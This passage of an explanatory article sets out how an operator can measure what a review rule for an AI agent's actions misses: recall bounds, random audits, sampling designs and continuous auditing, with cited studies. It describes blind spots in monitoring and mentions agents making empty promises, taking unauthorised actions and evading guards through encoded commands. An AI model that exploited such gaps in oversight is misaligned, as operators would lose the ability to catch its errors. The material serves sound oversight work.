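The checks on the experts' accuracy were limited. Elmer and colleagues mixed in 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts. The median estimate for these was above 50%, and none was below the 25% to 50% category. Because all 30 had recovered and the experts saw their records up to discharge, this is weak evidence of the experts' accuracy on harder cases. When experts reviewed 34 cases again at least a year later, they usually gave the same answer or one a single category away, which shows consistency but not accuracy.

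The experts may also share the treating doctors' mistakes. If doctors believe that a certain sign means a patient will not recover, they withdraw life support, the patient dies, and the death seems to confirm the belief. The experts had trained under the same conditions and knew that the patients they were judging had died. Elmer and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used these judgements to train models on nearly the same patients. Of 2,497 patients, 1,068 had known outcomes and 1,429 had only expert estimates. For each patient in the second group, they converted the experts' categories to probabilities and averaged them. Training penalised the model for errors on known outcomes and, with an adjustable weight, for differing from the experts'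 average. The versions that used expert estimates also gave extra weight to patients with known poor outcomes.

The results below include the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and a model that always predicts 50% scores 0.25.

| Training | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average distance from experts, unknown outcomes |
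|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate weight on experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Heavy weight on experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The AUC barely changes, so the models would look equally good on a test of how well they rank patients with known outcomes. Yet their predictions for the other patients differ greatly. The model trained only on known outcomes gave those patients much higher chances of recovery than the experts did. Its estimates may have been too high, because it was trained on a group in which 68% recovered and it used only nine early clinical features, while the experts could see the scans. The experts may also have been too pessimistic, and no data can show which explanation is right.

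The model closest to the experts may not be the best. Most expert estimates were 1% or lower, so a model can get close to them by predicting a low chance of recovery for everyone. The heavily weighted model did roughly this, lowering its predictions even for patients who had recovered, so its Brier score is worse than that of a constant 50% prediction. Shen and colleagues warn against mistaking agreement with the experts for accuracy. If a hospital used such a model to decide when to withdraw treatment, patients who might have recovered could die, and their deaths would appear to confirm the low estimates that the model shares with the experts.

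Averaging the estimates also hides disagreement. Elmer and colleagues warn that an average may be meaningless when experts reason in fundamentally different ways, and suggest using the most optimistic and most pessimistic estimates as a range instead.

An operator needs judgements of this kind mainly for blocked actions, which never ran. Suppose reviewers blocked the 200 flagged actions they judged wrong, and three other people independently assess what each would have done. They agree that 120 would have caused harm and 20 would not, but disagree about the other 60. The rule then caught between 120 and 180 real errors. If it missed 180, as at k = 1, its recall is between 40% and 50%, below the 53% calculated by counting every block as correct. The assessors should not know which actions were blocked. The operator should also include harmless and harmful actions that did run, to measure how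 often the assessors are right.

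## What can an operator claim about actions nobody reviewed?

An operator can claim very little from its existing log about the 8,900 actions that nobody reviewed. Without further assumptions, the review rule's recall could be anywhere from 2% to 99%. But the unreviewed actions have already run, so people can still read a random sample of them, and a few hundred are enough to narrow that range.

### What the log supports without an audit

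| Claim | Supported? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of flagged actions were wrong | Yes | People reviewed all 1,000 |
| At least 202 of the 10,000 actions were wrong | Yes | Errors nobody saw can only raise the count |
| 2% of auto-approved actions were wrong | No | People chose which 100 to open |
| The rule flags 53% of errors, or 99% | No | Nobody knows the total number of errors |
| A higher threshold would be safe | No | The log shows the errors it would add, but not how many already get through |

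Both supported claims assume that reviewers do not mark correct actions as errors. The 20% figure also assumes that reviewers miss no errors, but the minimum count does not, because a missed error only makes the true number higher. To check the minimum, the operator can have a second person review only the 202 recorded errors. If that person confirms 185 of them, the operator can claim at least 185 errors.

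*Empty Commitments* (2026), a paper on AI agents that promise things they cannot do, makes a minimum claim of this kind. An automatic checker counted failed replies, and people labeled 400 replies to test its reliability. Missed failures could only lower the measured rate, but false alarms could raise it, and nearly a third of the checker's alarms in this test were false. The paper therefore recalculated the rate, counting every alarm that the human labels contradicted as a non-failure and adding nothing for missed failures. The failure rate in what it calls naive deployment was still at least 31.5%.

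### Raising the threshold and lowering it

If the operator raises the risk score threshold for review, some actions that were previously reviewed will run unreviewed, but people have already labelled actions of that kind. Suppose the 400 flagged actions with the lowest scores contain 12 of the 200 errors. Letting them run unreviewed would have cut reviewing by 40% and let 12 more errors through. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate of 12 in 400 runs from 1.6% to 5.2%, so the operator should expect between 6 and 21 extra errors in a similar log.

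The log also shows how much recall would fall in relative terms. The stricter threshold flags 188 errors instead of 200, and the total number of errors is the same under both, so

new recall / old recall = 188 / 200 = 94%

The operator knows the ratio between recall before and after the fall, but not either value. If recall was 53%, it falls to 49%, and if it was 99%, it falls to 93%.

That is still not enough to call the higher threshold safe. Suppose the operator can tolerate 100 unreviewed errors per 10,000 actions. The higher threshold adds 12 to the number that already get through, but the log is consistent with any existing number from 2 to 8,902, so the operator can't tell whether the total would exceed 100.

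After the change, the 400 actions no longer get labels either, so the operator would not notice if a new version of the agent started getting more of them wrong. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes the same loss of overlap at a gate that decides which of an agent's proposed actions run. Its remedy is to give every candidate a minimum chance of running. Randomizing only among the candidates that pass the cutoff does not help, because the others still have no chance. For a review rule, the equivalent is a minimum chance of review for every action, however low its score.

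The effect of lowering the threshold is harder to estimate, because most of the actions below it have no labels. Suppose the operator wants to know how many errors people would find if the rule also flagged the next 1,000 actions. Actions just below the threshold probably resemble the 400 just above it, 3% of which were wrong. If errors never become more common as the score falls, at most 3% of the 8,900 unlabelled actions are wrong. That is at most 267 errors, so recall would be at least 43%. But this assumption would again fail if there were mistakes that the score doesn't detect.

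A test set in which every action has a label avoids the problem. Turan could compute a guard's miss rate, the share of dangerous actions it let through, at any threshold because the 125 labels did not depend on the guard's decisions. But Turan deliberately chose hard cases, including 54 ambiguous actions, such as installing a package, and 23 disguised or hostile ones, such as an encoded command to delete files. An operator cannot use the miss rate on these cases to work out how many errors its own agent makes in ordinary work.

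### Three hundred actions chosen by chance

A *random audit* is human review of auto-approved actions chosen by chance, not by risk score or suspicion. The 100 actions that people happened to open are not a random audit. Suppose software draws 300 of the 8,900 unlabelled actions at random, and reviewers find no errors in them.

1. If the true error rate among the 8,900 is p, the chance of finding no errors in 300 is about (1 − p)³⁰⁰.
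2. Setting this chance to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember.
3. An error rate of 1% among 8,900 actions is 89 errors.
4. Recall is therefore at least 200 / (202 + 89) = 69%.

The 95% confidence level means that if the unlabelled actions contained 89 or more errors, an audit of this size would have at most about a 5% chance of finding none. At that confidence level, the 300 reviews raise the lower bound on recall from the worst-case 2% to 69%, without any assumption about why people opened some actions and not others. The upper limit on the error rate for the whole log falls from 91.0% to 2.9%.

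An audit will often find something. The table gives the results for three possible findings, with 95% confidence intervals where there were errors.

| Errors found in 300 | Error rate, unlabelled actions | Errors among the 8,900 | Recall of the review rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | at most 1.0% | at most 89 | at least 69% |
| 3 | 1.0% (0.2% to 2.9%) | 89 (18 to 258) | 69% (43% to 91%) |
| 6 | 2.0% (0.7% to 4.3%) | 178 (66 to 383) | 53% (34% to 75%) |

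For three errors, the limits on recall are 200 / (202 + 258) = 43% and 200 / (202 + 18) = 91%. This range is wide even after a day or more of reading, and it narrows slowly as the sample grows. With 12 errors in 1,200 actions, the estimate would still be 69%, and the interval would run from about 56% to 81%.

An operator can also work backwards from the claim it wants to make. To claim a recall of at least 80%, it must show that there were no more than 250 errors in total, and so no more than 48 among the unlabelled actions, a rate of 0.54%. This requires auditing about 560 of those actions and finding no errors. A claim of 90% requires auditing about 1,300 with the same result.

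The software should draw the actions individually from the whole log. If it instead drew ten whole sessions of 30 actions each, the calculation would not hold, because an agent that misunderstands a task may get most of one session wrong and the next entirely right.

The chance of selection can differ between actions, provided the operator knows what it is for each one. Suppose the unlabelled actions are 2,000 shell commands and 6,900 file edits, and the operator expects 3% of the commands and 0.3% of the edits to be wrong. Neyman allocation, a standard formula, sets each group's share of the sample in proportion to its size multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's expected error rate. For a sample of 300, that means about 143 commands and 157 edits. In the estimate, each audited command then counts as about 14 commands and each audited edit as about 44 edits. Wrong guesses about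 the two error rates make the estimate less precise but do not bias it.

The first round of an audit can also show where to look next. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) concerns research that uses labels assigned by AI. In a pilot audit of 350 LinkedIn records, people found 62 cases that the model had missed and 8 that it had wrongly flagged. Misses caused an estimated 91% of the resulting bias (90% interval: 58% to 99%). The paper's procedure therefore uses the second round to audit records the model had not flagged. Once a rule about location was added, misses caused about half of the bias, so the procedure splits the second round between flagged and unflagged records.

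### Testing an imputation model

The same 300 labels can test any method of filling in the missing outcomes, just as randomly approved loans did for credit scoring. The operator writes down what the method predicts for the audited actions and compares that with what reviewers find. Suppose they find 3 errors:

| Assumption about unlabelled actions | Errors expected in 300 | Chance of a result at least this far off, in the same direction |
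|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5% wrong | 1.5 | 19% |
| 2% wrong, like the 100 people opened | 6 | 15% |
| 4% wrong | 12 | 0.2% |
| 10% wrong, from a model trained on flagged actions | 30 | practically 0% |

The audit rules out the first and last assumptions and makes 4% very unlikely. It cannot distinguish between 0.5% and 2%, which imply recalls of 81% and 53% respectively.

A method can also predict the right total but be wrong about which kinds of actions contain the errors. If a model predicts three errors, all in deletions, and reviewers find three, all in file edits, the total matches, but a rule that sent more deletions to reviewers would catch none of the errors. The operator has to compare predictions with findings for each kind of action, and three errors are too few for that. It also has to record the model's predictions before anyone reviews the audited actions, because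 a model trained on the reviewers' labels would appear to predict them well.

A flawed model can still be useful, because the audit measures its average error and the operator can subtract it:

corrected rate = average prediction for all 8,900 + average of (label − prediction) in the audit

Suppose a model predicts an average error rate of 1.5% for the 8,900 actions. The 300 audited actions happened to be somewhat riskier than average, so the model predicted 5.4 errors among them, but reviewers found 3. The correction is (3 − 5.4) / 300, or −0.8 percentage points, which lowers the estimated rate to 0.7%. That implies about 62 errors and a recall of 76%. Because the audit sampled actions at random, the corrected rate is right on average even if the model is poor, though a good model makes it more precise.

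*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) used a correction of this type in a simulation with 48 kinds of agent run. Estimating each kind from a separate set of 600 labels gave a mean absolute error of 0.188, and the kinds that had enough labels made up only 21% of the runs of interest. With 4,800 labels, the error was still 0.077. Labelling a random 12% of the runs of interest and applying the correction reduced the error to about 0.02. The paper does not give the number of runs, so the comparison does not show which approach needs fewer labels.

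### Two audits of automatic rules

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested when AI models act on their own and when they ask the user first. In part of the study, the models carried out tasks with simulated tools, and an automatic rule accepted a tool call only if it matched the intended action in every argument. The rule accepted 656 calls and rejected 477. To find out how often it was wrong, Pochampally drew a random sample of 100 accepted and 100 rejected calls. Two reviewers independently labelled all 200 without knowing whether the rule had accepted a call or which model had made it.

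Both reviewers judged that all 100 accepted calls did materially the same thing as the intended action. But they said the same of 88 and 92 of the rejected ones. For the first reviewer, weighting the two groups by their real sizes gives

0.579 × 100% + 0.421 × 87.1% = 94.6%

The 87.1% differs slightly from 88 in 100 because the sample also weighted models differently. The second reviewer's total was 96.4%. Anyone who trusted the rule would have reported 57.9%.

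Even with a score of 100 out of 100, the rule may have made some errors. The lower end of Pochampally's 95% interval is 96.3%, so up to 24 of the 656 accepted calls might have done something else. By the second reviewer's labels, about 41 of the rejected calls did something else. The rule's recall for such calls could therefore be as low as 41 / (41 + 24), or 63%, although the audit found none that it had missed.

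When the count is zero, the upper limit on the error rate also depends on the formula. In another part of the study, no model took the forbidden action in 268 episodes where the user refused permission. Pochampally puts the upper limit at 1.41%, using the Wilson method, which is more cautious than the calculation above. For 0 errors in 300, the Wilson method gives an upper limit of 1.3% instead of 1.0%, and a recall of at least 64% instead of 69%.

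The reviewers agreed much less about whether a call was correct, a label they could choose to add. The first marked 197 calls correct and 3 uncertain. The second marked 192 correct and 8 incorrect. They gave the same answer for 191 of the 200, or 95.5%, but two people who call nearly everything correct will agree most of the time by accident. Here the agreement expected by chance is 0.985 × 0.96, or 94.6%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the reviewers filled:

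κ = (0.955 − 0.9456) / (1 − 0.9456) = 0.173

The two reviewers never marked the same call incorrect. Pochampally says they differed over how to judge calls that departed from the intended action, such as safer substitutions, and he does not treat correctness as a validated measure. Kappa was 0.687 on the narrower question of whether the call matched the intended action. Both reviewers came from his lab, and the scenarios were synthetic.

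Disagreement of this size would make the statistics from the agent log unreliable. Suppose two people audit the same 300 actions and mark errors at the same rates as these reviewers, so that one finds none and the other finds 12. The first result implies a recall of at least 69%, while the second gives an estimate of 36%. Before the audit, the operator needs a written definition of an error that covers cases such as an agent doing less than it was asked. Two people should label at least part of the sample, and the operator should report both counts.

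*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), on the side effects of agents that use tools, also checked both the actions an automatic rule flagged and those it permitted. A majority of its human judges considered 6 of the 58 flagged actions authorised and none of the 48 permitted actions unauthorised. Finding no errors in 48 actions is still compatible with an error rate of about 6%. The judges chose "unsure" in 75 of 318 ratings, almost a quarter. An operator who counts every "unsure" as correct, or leaves such actions out, is again making an assumption about missing labels.

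### What a random label costs

To learn how a random sample of applicants would repay, a lender has to make some bad loans. With the loan terms that Kozodoi and colleagues assumed, and the 66% default rate among Monedo's randomly approved applicants, the lender would lose about $80 per loan on average, or roughly $24,000 on 300 loans.

Lenders can limit the loss by giving up some of the information. In *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025) propose that a lender sometimes approve applicants below its usual cutoff, but never below a second, lower limit. This avoids the riskiest loans, but the lender learns nothing directly about applicants below the lower limit. They also suggest offering some applicants a very small loan or a credit card with a low limit. This costs less than a full loan, but the label is less reliable,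 because someone who repays a small loan might default on a large one.

To collect labels at random, a court would have to release some people whom a judge would have detained. If one of them commits a crime, no budget for the experiment can make up for the harm to the victim. Some would return to court without incident and be spared jail, but the court cannot know in advance who they are.

The audit does no new damage, because the actions ran anyway, so the agent operator mostly needs time to read them. At five minutes per action, 300 actions take 25 hours. Some will take longer, since a reviewer may have to read much of a session to understand one command. The operator should spread the work over several days, because tired reviewers miss more errors.

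Blocked actions are the exception, because someone has to run a blocked command to learn whether it would have caused harm, just as a lender has to grant a loan to learn whether the applicant would repay it. Running the command in a copy of the system can make this safer, provided the command does not send messages, spend money or otherwise affect anything outside the copy.

### Following up refused trades

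Refused cases are also easy to observe in a financial market, because an asset still has a price after a system declines to buy it. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* describes an automated system that decides which newly issued crypto tokens to buy, refuses most of them, and can keep recording the prices of those it refuses. Over almost nine days in April 2026, the system recorded 2,997 refusals of 457 tokens. Later prices were available for 1,455 of these refusals (48.55%), counting only cases in which the recorded reason for refusal was the same in both files.

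The paper makes no claim about what the refused trades would have earned. A purchase would have moved the price, and the order might not have gone through. An operator has the same difficulty working out what blocked actions would have done.

Prices were missing for more than half of the refusals, and not at random. Coverage was 72% for refusals by one filter and 33% for those by another. According to an October 2026 correction to the paper's original explanation, the tracker had not followed the schedule that the paper proposes. About a quarter of the refusals happened before the tracker took its first sample. After that, it kept only one record per token, so a new refusal of the same token ended the follow-up of the previous one. Every later refusal has an outcome if the same token was not refused again within about ten minutes.

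An operator who relies on automatic follow-up could lose labels in the same way. Software might check whether anyone reverses an agent's edit within a week, but restart the week whenever the agent edits the same file. The most heavily edited files would then have the fewest completed checks, and those may be the files where the agent is struggling. With a random audit, the operator at least knows which 300 actions should have been labeled and can follow up on any missing labels.

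### Auditing continuously

An audit describes one log, and its result may no longer hold once the agent changes. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) offers a procedure for checking decisions as they arrive. A person reviews every decision whose confidence score is below a moving threshold, and each decision above it has a small chance γ of review. An error found above the threshold raises it sharply, because that error represents 1/γ errors, while an error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. The operator chooses a target α for the share of all errors that escape review. On average over the random choices, and with no assumptions about the data or the scores, the actual share differs from α by at most (1/η + 1/γ) / n, where η sets the size of the threshold's steps and n is the expected number of errors. With η at 0.02 and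 γ at 5%, this margin is 70/n. If 10,000 actions contain 380 errors, the margin is 18 percentage points, so a target of 10% guarantees only that no more than 28% escape on average. If they contain 40 errors, the margin exceeds 100 points and the procedure guarantees nothing. For rare errors, the paper offers a version that limits unreviewed errors as a share of all decisions. Its margin here is 0.7 points, but an operator can meet that limit with a rule that misses most of the errors. Both versions assume that the reviewer is always right. In the paper's tests on screening harmful responses from language models, where 21% to 30% of the responses were unsafe, the share of errors that escaped was close to the target or slightly above it.

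### Where reading is not enough

An audit cannot undo an action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that agents' mistakes can be costly or irreversible, and argues for human supervision while the agent is running. A random audit is also likely to miss a single disaster. If one of the 8,900 unlabelled actions leaked a customer database, there is a 3.4% chance that it is among the 300 audited. Where one error would be intolerable, the operator needs backups, restricted permissions or review before the action runs.

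Other errors are only discovered later. Suppose reviewers read the 300 actions after a week and find 3 errors, but another 3 of the same actions turn out to be wrong when the quarterly accounts close. The error rate then rises from 1% to 2%, and estimated recall falls from 69% to 53%. The operator can allow for this by keeping the list of audited actions and a copy of the files as they were, then checking the same 300 again after a few months, because a fresh sample would not show how many errors the first reading missed.

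Reviewers cannot recognise some errors. If they recognise only half of the errors they read, a clean audit of 300 actions limits the true error rate to 2% instead of 1%. The rule's recall is then at least 53%, provided that reviewers caught every error among the flagged actions. The operator can estimate the share of errors that reviewers recognise by mixing actions with known errors into the audit, but only for mistakes that someone knew how to plant. If nobody on the staff knows that a tax rule has changed, reviewers will approve every action that applies the old one, and reading all 8,900 would not reveal the error. An operator should therefore limit its claim to errors that its reviewers can recognise.
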